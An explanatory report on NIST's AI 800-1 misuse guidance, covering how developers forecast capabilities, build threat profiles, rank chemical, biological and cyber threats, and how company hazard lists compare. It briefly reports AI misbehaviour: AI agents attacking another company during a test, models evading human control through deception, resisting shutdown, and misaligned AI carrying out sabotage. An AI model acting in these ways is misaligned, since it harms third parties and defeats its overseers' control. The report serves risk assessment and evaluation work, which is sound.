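# How hazardous AI capabilities are chosen, ranked and tested under NIST-style guidance

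## What NIST's guidance asks developers and auditors to do

Hazardous-capability tests are meant to show whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, things that cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a chemical weapon. Developers run many of these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. The models tested are mostly foundation models, which are large systems that a developer trains on a very broad range of data and other people then use for their own purposes.

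A model that writes software, explains chemistry and holds a conversation has more possible bad uses than anyone can list. Realistic tests are also expensive. Some need a laboratory, and some need weapons experts, who are scarce and guard much of what they know. Nobody can test for everything, so someone has to decide which capabilities to look for, which threats come first, and what test result would show that the model has a capability.

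In the United States, the main public guidance on that decision comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and its AI guidance is voluntary. It released its general guidance, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, on 26 January 2023.

The framework sorts the work into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map establishes what an AI system is for and what harm it could cause. Measure covers testing and tracking that harm, and Manage covers the organisation's response. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which details these functions, organisations should start measurement with the most significant risks identified under Map and document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The framework gives little help with choosing what to test, because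 it covers AI systems of every kind and harms as different as privacy loss and environmental damage.

### AI 800-1 and its seven objectives

NIST's narrower document on misuse is AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The current version is the second public draft (2025). It covers deliberate misuse that could harm public safety or national security. NIST's examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

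The draft of AI 800-1 does not cover accidents or smaller specialised models, although NIST concedes in a footnote that people can misuse many of those models as well. NIST defines a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An auditor who relied on AI 800-1 alone would therefore overlook a small protein-design model, however dangerous its capabilities.

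NIST wrote the draft mainly for the company that first develops a model, since that company knows most about the model and controls its first release. The draft has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before development, work out how malicious people might use the model and how much harm could follow.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk. Decide which safeguards each expected capability would call for, and set aside the time and resources.
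3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if theft of the model would itself be dangerous.
4. Measure misuse risk. Test what the model can do and whether people can get around its safeguards.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment, and change or delay the release if the safeguards fall short.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse after release.
7. Disclose how the organisation has done all of this.

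For each objective, NIST lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of documents that would show the work was done. A developer may use a different practice, in which case NIST suggests explaining in writing why it works at least as well.

The most important link for choosing tests is between Objective 1 and Objective 4. Under Objective 4, NIST tells developers to measure the specific capabilities that their own risk assessments under Objective 1 identified, and to keep a list of the tasks they used to test each threat. Any threat that developers miss under Objective 1 will therefore go untested under Objective 4.

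### The basic terms

NIST defines misuse risk, proxy model and threat profile in the glossary of AI 800-1, and marginal risk in the document's statement of scope. The glossary has no entry for capability threshold or benchmark, so the table uses their usual meanings. The company Scale AI built DualChem, the benchmark in the last row, in partnership with NIST, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The other examples are invented.

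| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | The risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, judged by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be | A criminal uses a model to write software that locks a hospital's files |
| Marginal risk | The risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models | A model that finds only the software flaws that free scanners already find adds very little |
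| Threat profile | A description of who might misuse a model, the chain of tasks they must complete, where the model helps, and the harm that results | A small gang wants a ransom from a hospital; the model helps it find a way in but not collect the money |
| Proxy model | An existing model, similar to the one being assessed, whose known abilities and record of misuse serve as a guide | A company's current model, when the company is planning the next one |
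| Capability threshold | A level of ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards or other action are needed | A company promises to restrict access once a model can break into a defended network unaided |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models | DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions |

NIST has worked with risk thresholds, which are easy to confuse with capability thresholds. The two differ because a very capable model may still pose a tolerable risk if few people can access it and its safeguards hold. In the first draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), NIST asked developers to define the level of misuse risk they would consider unacceptable for each threat profile, after weighing the model's benefits.

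The main text of the second draft no longer includes a practice of naming an unacceptable level of risk in advance. Instead, NIST asks developers to match safeguards to expected capabilities and to consider the risk in light of their own "organizational risk tolerances". Developers set the limit themselves under both drafts, but under the 2024 version an outsider could at least have asked to see it before the test results came in.

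### From a forecast to a decision

Put end to end, the parts of AI 800-1 that concern the choice of tests form a chain:

> anticipated capability → threat profile → risk assessment → test → decision about release

Take a company that is planning the successor to a model that already finds simple flaws in short pieces of code. (The case is invented, but each step follows the 2025 draft.)

The company starts by forecasting what the new model will be able to do. It could extrapolate from size, since more data, computing power and parameters usually improve performance. NIST regards these as rough guides with an uncertain relationship to any particular capability, and it prefers evidence from proxy models, especially widely used and well-studied ones. The company therefore examines how often people have misused its current model, how useful that model is for real tasks, and how well its safeguards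 have held. It also looks at weaker models, because a risk that a weaker model already presents deserves priority in testing a stronger one. The less the planned model resembles its proxies, the less reliable the forecast is. If the forecast is uncertain and could include dangerous abilities, NIST advises considering more frequent testing during development.

Suppose the company concludes that the new model will probably find flaws in full-sized programs. It then writes threat profiles, one of which describes a criminal group that wants ransom money. The group has to pick a target, find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get in, stay unnoticed and collect payment, and the model may help with only two or three of those tasks. Another profile describes a government that wants to spy. NIST separates such cases because a criminal organisation and a state would use the same capability in different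 ways. The company also records how it selected its profiles and why it thinks they cover enough of the possible threats.

NIST's 2024 draft put the list of threat profiles first and the estimate of the model's capabilities third. The 2025 draft reversed the order, so the profiles are based on the estimate. This keeps the list manageable and avoids work on threats that the model could not plausibly advance, but a capability with no precedent in any proxy model may never get a profile. To partly address this, NIST says a developer can let outside experts experiment freely with unfinished versions of the model, and should have a plan for adding profiles as research identifies new risks.

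The company next assesses the risk by estimating, for each profile, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, in numbers or in words. To judge the marginal risk, it must compare what the criminal group could already do with existing tools against how much cheaper, more frequent or more effective its attacks would become with the new model. It also considers how many such groups exist, how motivated they are, and what obstacles they face apart from the model. For a biological threat, the obstacle might be access to physical materials, and NIST notes that controls on such materials may matter far more than anything a model can do.

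NIST defines risk as a composite of probability and magnitude, but the main text gives no formula for combining them and no common scale, so two companies could assess the same profiles in good faith and rank them differently.

The company then tests the model, and NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests. Failure on an easy task is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, because a model that cannot find flaws in short snippets of code almost certainly cannot find them in a large, realistic program. Success is much weaker evidence that the ability is present, and NIST warns that a cheap benchmark may suggest a danger that more rigorous and realistic testing does not confirm. If the result of a cheap test is worrying or unclear, that is a reason to run a more rigorous and realistic one.

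This reasoning saves a great deal of money, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the cheap task is easier than the harmful one, and NIST relies on expert judgement for that. The second is that the testers got the best performance out of the model, a process called elicitation. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions and no tools. NIST therefore tells evaluators to maximise performance by adjusting prompts, adding supporting software, or fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the company should allow for the difference when it reads the scores, because a poor score would otherwise be falsely reassuring.

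The last step is the release decision. The company has people try to defeat the model's safeguards, then estimates the risk that remains with them in place. If it cannot manage that risk adequately, it should decide whether to change or delay the release. NIST also suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the estimated risk and the risk the company expects in the real world, with a wider margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. In the invented case, the company might first give the model to security professionals so that they can repair flaws before criminals find them. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would be a different sort of decision because the company has almost no way to recall copies once they are in circulation.

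NIST suggests that developers compare their past risk predictions with the actual effects of earlier models, where they can get the information, and use what they learn in the next forecast. The comparison would show whether a developer's way of choosing threats works.

### What an auditor can check

In AI 800-1, NIST expects outside evaluators and auditors to complement the developer's own work and help define standards for the field. It points them to the objectives on identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring misuse.

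Most of what auditors would use is in the guidance's lists of suggested documents. With those documents, an auditor could compare the threat profiles with the test results to find any profile that no test addresses. The auditor could also read the developer's argument that the profiles cover enough, rerun a test from its written method, and examine why the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable.

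An auditor sees only what the developer chooses to write down and hand over. The documents in NIST's guidance are examples of what a developer might keep, and NIST leaves room to withhold sensitive ones or share them only with national security authorities. NIST also sets no acceptable level of risk, so the auditor cannot check a model against a public standard and can only check the developer's reasoning against the developer's own stated tolerance.

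### History and present status

NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on it, according to NIST's notice *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and accepted comments until 15 March. The new draft added three appendices, covering the measurement of misuse risk, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk and adapted the text for developers who publish their models openly.

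NIST wrote both drafts in response to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines for testing such models. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. The revocation removed the instruction to write the guidance but did not affect the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that NIST also cites in the draft. Because the guidance was voluntary from the start, no company gained or lost a legal duty.

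The US AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, wrote both drafts. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Slides by NIST (2025) describe the new centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI has since signed testing agreements with developers including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

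The centre's name changed again in the autumn of 2026. An executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its earlier evaluations still carry the name CAISI.

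NIST has apparently not updated AI 800-1 since January 2025. CAISI opened a companion draft on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, for comment from 30 January to 31 March 2026, as it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In mid-November 2026, NIST's list of recent AI news included the papers AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 but no final version of AI 800-1 or AI 800-2, so anyone following either of those two is working from a draft.

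The older framework, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the framework's online edition. These removals probably affect the passages on demographically diverse teams more than those on choosing and measuring risks.

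The change in the centre's remit may have a larger effect on which threats are chosen. NIST now directs its evaluations of national security risk towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples do not include abusive imagery, which AI 800-1 also covers.

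## How experts identify the threats worth testing for

A developer who follows AI 800-1 identifies threats in two steps before training the model. The developer first forecasts what the model will be able to do (Practice 1.1), then uses the forecast to develop threat profiles (Practice 1.2).

For the forecast, NIST asks the developer to name its proxy models, list which of their capabilities could help someone cause harm, and state how it expects the new model to differ. The forecast's reliability depends partly on how well the proxy models were tested. If nobody tested the older model properly on chemistry, a lack of worrying results there is a poor guide to what its successor can do.

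Each threat profile then has four parts: the actor, the chain of tasks (including those that don't involve AI), the model's relevance to each task, and the harm. The judgement about relevance largely determines which tests are worth running. If a group's main obstacle is finding a laboratory, testing the model's chemistry knowledge will reveal little about whether the group could carry out an attack.

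NIST suggests using real data, case studies or expert opinion to write the profiles and find gaps in the list. The mix varies by field. Defenders have recorded many cyberattacks, but there is so little historical data on chemical and biological attacks that the existing risk is hard to estimate, and weapons experts have to reason about attacks that mostly haven't happened.

### Chemical and biological threats

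In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST separates states from everyone else. States often have teams of scientists, specialised facilities and long-term aims. Non-state actors usually lack some of these, and the appendix gives three types:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and perhaps access to a suitable facility
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant branch of biology
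- a lone person or small group with harmful intentions but little expertise or money

The developer can describe each type of actor by its scientific experience, available time, access to materials, and skill with AI models. That skill includes getting around a model's safeguards or stealing the model, so someone with poor laboratory skills could still be good at getting help from AI.

The developer also needs scenarios. The appendix lists three broad ones: releasing a known agent that spreads from person to person, releasing a known chemical or non-transmissible agent among a large number of people, and designing a new or enhanced agent.

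Once experts have identified an actor and a scenario, they decide what to test by asking what currently stops the actor from carrying out the scenario and whether a model could remove that obstacle. NIST groups these obstacles into technical, operational and motivational barriers.

Technical barriers are the scientific difficulties of making and delivering an agent. One is the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. A model might lower these barriers by giving detailed guidance or helping to work out why an experiment failed.

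Operational barriers include premises, equipment, materials, money, staff and suppliers' checks on their customers. A model might help someone work out the minimum they need, although it cannot provide a building.

Motivational barriers are the reasons people never attempt an attack. The idea may not occur to them, the work may look too hard, or they may fear that investigators will trace the attack to them. A model could make a daunting project seem manageable and reduce the need for accomplices. These barriers are probably the hardest to study, because a test would have to show whether using a model makes someone more willing to attempt an attack.

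How much a capability matters depends on who is using it. Laboratory guidance might help a lone novice a lot but add very little for a trained biologist, who already has the skill but may be short of materials. The novice also has no laboratory, however, and lowering technical barriers may not lead to much harm while operational barriers remain. NIST lists this interplay among the field's main difficulties because it makes a model's score on a task hard to translate into risk.

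Experts also have to consider how much legitimate use a capability has. NIST classes laboratory troubleshooting as "high-impact dual-use" because it helps honest researchers too. It classes assistance with spreading an agent or evading biosecurity checks as "predominantly harmful".

NIST does not expect a company to do all this alone. The company knows what its model can do, but government agencies know more about particular groups and past incidents and can supply suitable threat profiles. The company's own panel should combine scientific and security expertise. The panel could use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The company should note where the experts agree and where they disagree. Detailed profiles are mainly needed when a model may extend what malicious people can do in chemistry or biology. For other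 models, a comparison with proxy models is usually enough.

### Cyber threats

Cyber attackers are too numerous to profile one by one, so NIST suggests grouping those who work in similar ways. The main division is between hackers linked to a state and criminals who want money. A developer can subdivide them by skill (such as whether they build their own tools or use ready-made ones) and by aim (such as spying or sabotage). Other attackers include groups that sell access to hacked networks, political "hacktivists", and individuals who simply want to do damage.

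Scale matters especially in this field, because attackers can repeat an automated step almost without limit. NIST describes three ways in which a model could increase the number or success of attacks:

- **Automation.** The same people carry out more attacks because the model does time-consuming work, such as gathering public information about targets.
- **Attainment.** Attacks succeed more often because attackers can use better techniques. A deceptive email written for one person may work better than a generic one, for example, but it takes longer to write.
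- **Accessibility.** More people can attack at all, because the model coaches non-experts through each phase.

A single capability can fall under all three. A model that writes convincing deceptive emails could let a skilled gang send more of them, a mediocre gang send better ones, and a newcomer start sending them. Which effect matters most depends on the actor, so experts have to specify the actor before they can judge how important the capability is.

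To find where a model could help, experts can work through existing taxonomies of attacks. ATT&CK, which the nonprofit MITRE maintains, catalogues techniques that real attackers have used. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages, from research on the target to the attacker's final goal. At each stage, the experts look for what NIST calls "bottlenecks", the points that hold this attacker back now, and ask whether the model would help more than existing hacking software does.

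### A cyber profile from start to finish

The invented company from the previous section expects its new model to find flaws in full-sized programs, and one of its profiles covers a gang that wants a ransom. Its experts first describe the gang as a few moderately skilled people who want money quickly and rely on software they buy from others. The experts then list the gang's tasks in order and judge how relevant the model is to each.

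| Task | How the gang manages now | What the new model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Research a target | Members read public information by hand | Automation: they could research many targets at once |
| Get into the network | They use flaws that are already public | Attainment: they could find flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Move through the network unnoticed | One skilled member does the work | Accessibility: less skilled members could do it with coaching |
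| Lock the files | Bought software does this reliably | Very little |
| Collect the ransom | They rely on outside contacts | Very little |

The next job is to find the bottleneck, which may come after the break-in even though the new capability helps with breaking in. Suppose incident reports show that such gangs can already enter more networks than they have time to exploit. The bottleneck would then be the single skilled member who does the work inside, and another way in would add little. If the company had tested only for flaw-finding, it would have wasted much of its effort.

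Before designing a test, the company needs more detail about the scenario, including which real tasks it involves. NIST suggests considering this because finding a common flaw in a website is much easier than finding one in a well-defended firewall, and the consequences differ too. NIST also suggests considering whether a gang member would direct the model at each step or leave it to work alone, because the test should imitate the expected use.

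The company also has to decide how reliable the model must be. A gang that tries an attack on its own copy of a program can fail a hundred times with little risk, but inside a closely monitored network, one clumsy action may alert the defenders. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts could therefore help the gang find a way in but be useless once they are inside. Lastly, the experts consider which defences the model would meet and whether it could adapt to them.

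The last part of the profile is the harm. The gang locks a hospital's files, and the hospital loses money and has to delay treatment. Evaluators can use the completed profile to specify two tests. The first is whether the model can find flaws in the kind of software that hospitals use, given many attempts. The second is whether it can guide a person of moderate skill through a defended network with few mistakes. Evaluators don't need to test ransom collection.

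Studying one gang's tasks this way can still miss victims whom nobody attacks at present. NIST also suggests using economic models of crime, which can reveal targets that are not worth an expert's time today. A small clinic may be safe only because attacking it would cost more than the clinic could pay, so cheaper attacks would put it at risk. Scenarios can also come from war games and past disasters, such as the several record-cost cyberattacks caused by worms, which are programs that spread by themselves.

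### Describing the attacker more exactly

A phrase such as "a few people with moderate skills" leaves a tester with many choices. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares how twelve AI developers described attackers in safety policies published by April 2026. The start-up Magic was unusually specific in one passage, describing a malicious person with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate. Microsoft's policy mentioned "low-skilled" actors, a label that could cover very different people. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or cyber threats.

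Zhang argues that this makes results hard to compare. Two companies may both report on the risk that a "novice" makes a weapon, when one means a biology student and the other means someone with no scientific training.

The proposed remedy is a taxonomy that describes any attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers, for 29 in all.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
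| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing products | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (for example, of biology or hacking) | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
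| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The paper is a master's project from Tsinghua University. Zhang built the taxonomy from attributes that recurred in published research on terrorism, weapons and cybersecurity. The tiers for most attributes come from existing theories, but those for money and time draw on records of real attacks. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million in today's money on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

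The evidence on time is weaker. Zhang combines terrorists' planning periods with the number of days hackers spent inside networks before detection, and concedes that these are different phases of an attack.

Two worked examples show why the extra detail is useful. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone with little money. The other is a five-person criminal gang with more money and AI skill, but little knowledge of its targets. The label "moderately capable" could fit both, but they need different tests. Because the researcher already has the knowledge, Zhang suggests recruiting trained scientists as test participants and testing whether the model helps with planning. For the gang, the test should show whether the model fills gaps in knowledge over several sessions.

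The examples also show that the tiers are hard to apply, even in the paper that introduces them. The researcher has hardly used AI beyond consumer products, which sounds like the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns the second, for people who run their own models. The gang rents its infrastructure but still receives the tier for attackers who control their own. Two companies could easily classify the same gang differently. The obvious next step is a trial in which several experts classify the same attackers, which the paper does not include.

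The taxonomy also covers only an attacker's capacities. It has no attribute for motive, so a developer would still need something like NIST's motivational barriers. The developer would also need the other three parts of a threat profile.

Zhang mainly had in mind developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot recall copies or monitor users, and attackers can remove the safeguards. These developers therefore have to consider every plausible attacker before release. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of attackers.

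If developers adopted the taxonomy, they would have to choose the attacker before the test and report that choice with the results. The attacker's tier would then determine things such as the budget, the number of attempts and whether testers may fine-tune the model. Zhang also proposes that an independent body check companies' tests against their stated profiles and keep a public register of the attackers covered, so that any gaps are at least visible.

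### Where the hazard lists agree and differ

Threat profiles describe particular attacks. An organisation also has a shorter list of broader hazards that it considers serious enough to look for. These lists look more alike than they are because organisations share a vocabulary.

The European Union lists four "specified systemic risks" in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

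Companies list the threats they test for in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and it keeps separate research categories for less settled threats. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its model Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold.

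Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets thresholds at two levels for chemical and biological weapons, and others for automated research and for misaligned AI that might carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1) covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as forms of misuse, and treats machine-learning research and misalignment separately.

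| Hazard | NIST | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Research category | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | No | Yes | Research categories | Yes | Yes |
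| Automated AI research | No | Not separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Only chemical and biological weapons appear on all five lists, and even there the actors differ. One Anthropic threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known kinds of weapon. Another concerns a well-funded team that wants to make a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19 and, without AI, would need one of a few leading specialists. Students could be participants in a test for the first threat but not the second.

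Anthropic's thresholds do not cover cyberattacks, but the company still takes them into account. Zhang notes that it kept its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic also handles some harms under other policies, including its usage policy. An auditor would therefore need to look beyond a company's list of thresholds to learn what it tests for.

NIST's list differs from the others partly because its method starts with a malicious person. This works well for sexual abuse imagery, where there are clear actors and the harm is already happening, but poorly for automated AI research. Anthropic worries that automated research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly, and that could happen without anyone malicious being involved.

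Loss of control does not fit either. But the definition of a dual-use foundation model that NIST quotes from Executive Order 14110 includes evading human control through deception as an example of a dangerous ability. A model could therefore fall under the guidance because of an ability for which the guidance offers no threat profile.

The lists also change. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The company added harmful manipulation in September 2025. Its definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. People could already imagine AI manipulation in 2024, so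 the omission probably reflected a judgement about priority or evidence. A hazard's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that experts think it harmless.

Laws may make the lists more similar. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. However, the company kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so it now covers its own priorities and the regulators' in separate documents.

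### Objections to the method

Outsiders have trouble judging whether the experts' list of threats is complete. NIST asks developers to explain why their profiles cover enough, but it also advises care in sharing detailed chemical or biological profiles, risk estimates for specific scenarios, or newly discovered routes to harm. This caution is justified, but it means the public may learn how a company chose its experts and what general types of attacker they considered, but not which attacks they listed. Agreement within the panel does not show that the list is complete, since experts with similar training may all overlook the same threat.

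In its comment on the first draft, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, accepted that the guidance was limited to misuse but asked for future guidance on accidents and misaligned models. It pointed out that the categories overlap, because a malicious person who uses a powerful model carelessly can also cause an accident.

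NIST still excludes accidents in its second draft, except that in the chemical and biological appendix it suggests organisations consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. OpenAI has since cited the Hugging Face incident, in which its own AI agents attacked another company during a test, as one reason to strengthen its controls. A profile that starts with a malicious user would not have covered that incident.

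MIRI also argued that forecasts of capability, imitations of attackers and the link between test scores and harm may all be so uncertain that the method's results should not guide decisions about misuse. It warned of a "false sense of security" and said that high uncertainty might be a reason not to release a powerful model widely.

The second draft partly does this. NIST describes the approaches as "still nascent" and tells developers to assess the uncertainty of their forecasts. When a forecast is uncertain, NIST calls for more testing and stronger safeguards, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a reason to withhold the model. This makes sense if rough profiles still help developers choose the right tests, but more testing won't help much if the profiles are mostly guesswork.

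One of MIRI's more practical requests was that the documentation for each threat profile spell out what the profile must contain. The second draft recommends the four parts, but the documentation it suggests is still just "a list of identified threat profiles", so a company could produce a list of titles. MIRI also wanted a record of how accurate past capability forecasts had been, and the second draft does suggest comparing earlier risk assessments with what happened. MIRI asked for numerical risk limits that outsiders review, such as a chance of no more than one in a thousand that a release kills over a thousand people, but NIST dropped the practice of naming an unacceptable level of risk.

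In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, called it a marked improvement that reflected several of the group's earlier suggestions, including advice for organisations other than developers. CDT's main remaining concern was that experts who work for the developer have an interest in the outcome of a risk assessment. It wanted NIST to recommend explicitly that developers use independent experts when they write threat profiles and design tests. In the second draft, NIST asks for independence in the teams that attack a model's safeguards, but not in the group that decides which threats to consider.

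CDT also asked NIST to say that social scientists count as experts. A computer scientist can judge whether a model could write malicious code, but knowing which groups would want to use it, or how abusive images usually spread, takes social science research. Most of a threat profile needs this kind of research, since only the model's relevance to each task is mainly a technical question. The motivational barriers in NIST's appendix, for example, involve psychology as much as biology. NIST has not issued a later draft in which to respond.

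## How threats are ranked with risk estimates

A developer usually has more threat profiles than it can test, so it has to rank them, and it can use the estimates of likelihood, impact and marginal risk that NIST asks for under Practice 1.3 of AI 800-1. A ranking can go out of date even if the model stays the same. If hospitals get better at spotting outbreaks, or suppliers stop checking their customers, the developer should revise its estimates.

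The method differs between the two fields that NIST covers in appendices. Chemical and biological attacks are rare, so experts judge those threats by three factors. Criminals attack computers constantly, so for most cyber threats a developer can start from current losses and estimate how much the model would add to them.

### Three factors for chemical and biological threats

NIST suggests choosing scenarios that span different scales of harm, then evaluating each by its severity, its counterfactual effect, and the likelihood that a model helps someone overcome a barrier.

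Severity is the size and reach of the harm if the attack succeeds. This harm includes illness, death, and damage to animals, plants, the economy or national security. A disease that spreads from person to person scores high because the harm keeps growing after the release. An agent that doctors can't reliably treat also scores high.

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it, and it varies with the actor. Some people would have a good chance of success without AI. For example, a professional laboratory may already be able to make a known pathogen, and legitimate suppliers sell some dangerous industrial chemicals.

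The last factor is what models will be able to do during the period the assessment covers. NIST expects models to help with technical barriers, such as developing a laboratory protocol, more readily than with operational ones, such as obtaining specialised equipment.

A scenario can rank high on one factor and low on another. The scores below are invented and range from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | Severity | Counterfactual effect | Likelihood of overcoming the barrier | Sum | Product |
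|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone novice releases a known contagious agent | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 25 |
| A trained team with a laboratory releases the same agent | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| An organised group releases a known chemical in a crowded place | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

The novice scores 5 for counterfactual effect because he could not attempt the attack today. He scores 1 for the barrier because he has no laboratory and a model can't give him one. The model could help the trained team with the remaining work, but the team would probably manage without it.

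The order also depends on how the developer combines the scores. Adding them puts the novice first and the chemical attack last, while multiplying them puts the chemical attack first. Multiplication makes more sense when every factor is necessary for the extra harm, because a score near zero on any one should bring the total near zero. Scores from 1 to 5 are only rough measures, though, since a severity of 4 does not mean twice as many deaths as a severity of 2. NIST doesn't prescribe a method, but it suggests that organisations document how they weighted the factors and treated uncertainty. An auditor who sees only the final ranking can't tell whether the order comes from the evidence or from the way the scores were combined.

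### Cyber threats and the 20% example

For cyber threats, NIST suggests estimating a baseline, which is the harm that a type of attack causes now. Figures published by insurers, police forces and security companies can help. The baseline should include the cost of defences and indirect losses, such as lost sales while systems are down. A developer can use other units for harms that are hard to express in money, such as loss of privacy.

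The developer then estimates how the model would change the baseline. NIST's example is a model that automates a task taking up 20% of the time an attacker spends on an operation. Suppose an attack takes ten days, two of which go on research that the model can now do. The attacker needs only eight days, so in forty days he can carry out five attacks instead of four. In general, if a model automates a share *f* of the work, the number of attacks rises by this factor:

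> 1 / (1 − f)

For *f* = 0.2, the factor is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If every attack does as much harm as before, the new risk is 1.25 times the baseline, so the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline. For a type of crime that costs $800 million a year, the model would add $200 million a year.

The number of possible attacks grows much faster than the share of work automated. Automating half the work doubles it, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Tests on single tasks could therefore greatly understate the danger of a model that takes over a whole operation.

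The true effect may be smaller. NIST assumes perfect efficiency in its example, but an attacker who spends half of the saved time checking the model's work saves only 10%, which allows about 1.11 times as many attacks. Attackers also tend to pick the easiest victims first, so additional targets may be harder to break into than the earlier ones were on average. Saving time may not lead to more attacks if it doesn't ease whatever limits the number of attacks.

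It may also be larger, because cheaper attacks can attract people who previously had better ways to make money. The model may also increase several factors at once. If it raises the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes and the success rate by 25% each, the total risk rises by a factor of 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.95. The marginal risk is then about 95% of the baseline, even though each effect alone would add only 25%.

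Scaling a baseline does not work for rare, severe events. If nobody has ever shut down a whole country's power grid, the recorded baseline is zero, and 1.25 times zero is still zero. For such cases NIST suggests this formula:

> marginal risk = impact × increase in likelihood

Suppose a hypothetical attack would cost $100 billion, and a model raises its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. The marginal risk is 0.002 × $100 billion, or $200 million a year, the same as in the example of ordinary crime. Ordinary crime causes a steady loss that defenders can observe and respond to, while the attack causes no loss in most years and a disaster in a few. A ranking by expected harm alone would treat the two threats as equal. The estimate for the attack is also much less reliable, because it depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can check against experience.

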